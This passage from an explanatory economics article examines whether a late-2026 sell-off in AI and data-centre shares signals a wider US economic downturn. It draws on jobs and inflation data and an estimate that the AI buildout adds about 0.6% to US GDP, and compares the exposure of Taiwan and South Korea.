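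Professional investors did no better at timing the market. On 5 November Jed Ellerbroek of Argent Capital Management said the sell-off in data-centre shares felt like "the capitulation phase", when the last discouraged owners sell. The Composite lost another 7% by 20 November. BlackRock's research institute upgraded American shares on 1 December, three days before the next large fall. BlackRock invests in data centres alongside MGX, so it also has an interest in a recovery.

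### Whether the wider economy was turning

American data from early December gave only weak support to Al Mubarak's other forecast, a reset in the wider economy:

| Measure | Latest figure | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs, November | 6,000 lost | Economists had expected a gain of about 90,000 |
| Unemployment rate, November | 4.0% | Down from 4.1% |
| Job openings, October | 7.7 million | Highest since May 2024 |
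| Manufacturing index, November | 55.4 (above 50 means growth) | 11th month of expansion in a row |
| Consumer sentiment, early December | 55.7 | Up from 51.5 in November |

The jobs figure is the only bad one. The government also cut its estimates for September and October by a combined 78,000, according to STL.News (2026), which makes the weakness look less like a one-off. But RTTNews' *Renewed AI Concerns Contribute To Significant Weakness On Wall Street* (2026) reports that October still had a gain of 144,000. The survey's margin of error is more than 100,000 jobs a month, so a loss of 6,000 can't be distinguished from a modest gain. If the economy had been shrinking, unemployment would probably have risen and manufacturers would not have been growing at close to their fastest pace in four years.

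The interest-rate data suggest an economy with too much inflation rather than too little activity. The Federal Reserve's preferred measure put inflation at 3.8%, almost double its 2% target. The Fed had raised its rate in September, and investors expected another increase on 9 December. Higher rates discourage borrowing and spending, which sometimes causes a recession. That would be a reasonable argument for Al Mubarak's forecast, but the reset would then result from inflation and have little to do with AI.

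How much a fall in AI spending could hurt the American economy depends on how much the boom has added to it. The economist Jason Furman estimated on 9 November 2026, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%. The effect is small for such a large investment boom because most of the money goes on imports, such as chips from Taiwan. The accompanying stock market boom, which makes shareholders richer and more willing to spend, brings the total to about 0.6%. Furman described the evidence of productivity gains from AI as "debatable and not large".

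If both effects disappeared within a single year, an economy that would otherwise have grown by 2% would grow by about 1.4%. If spending fell by 40%, the severe reading of a reset, the loss from construction alone would be roughly 0.12% of GDP. On these figures, a reset in the AI buildout would slow the American economy but would not be enough to cause a recession.

This calculation probably understates the danger. It leaves out losses to lenders, and a company that loses money on data centres may also cut jobs elsewhere. Share prices could fall by more than they rose during the boom. Companies plan to spend much more in 2027, so a later halt in spending would reduce GDP more than an immediate one.

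Al Mubarak was also talking about the global economy, and some countries are more exposed than the United States. The boom has such a small effect on American GDP because it relies on imports, which Taiwan and South Korea supply. Taiwan's stock market lost a record 17.5% in the week of his remark, and South Korea's main index fell 6% on 25 November. Europe has fewer AI companies, and its broad share index was down only 0.5% that afternoon.

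None of the American figures can show much about the effects of the sell-off. The November jobs survey covers the pay period that includes the 12th of the month, and most of that period came before the stock market's worst week. The December survey, which the government normally publishes in early January, will be the first to show whether employers cut jobs afterwards.
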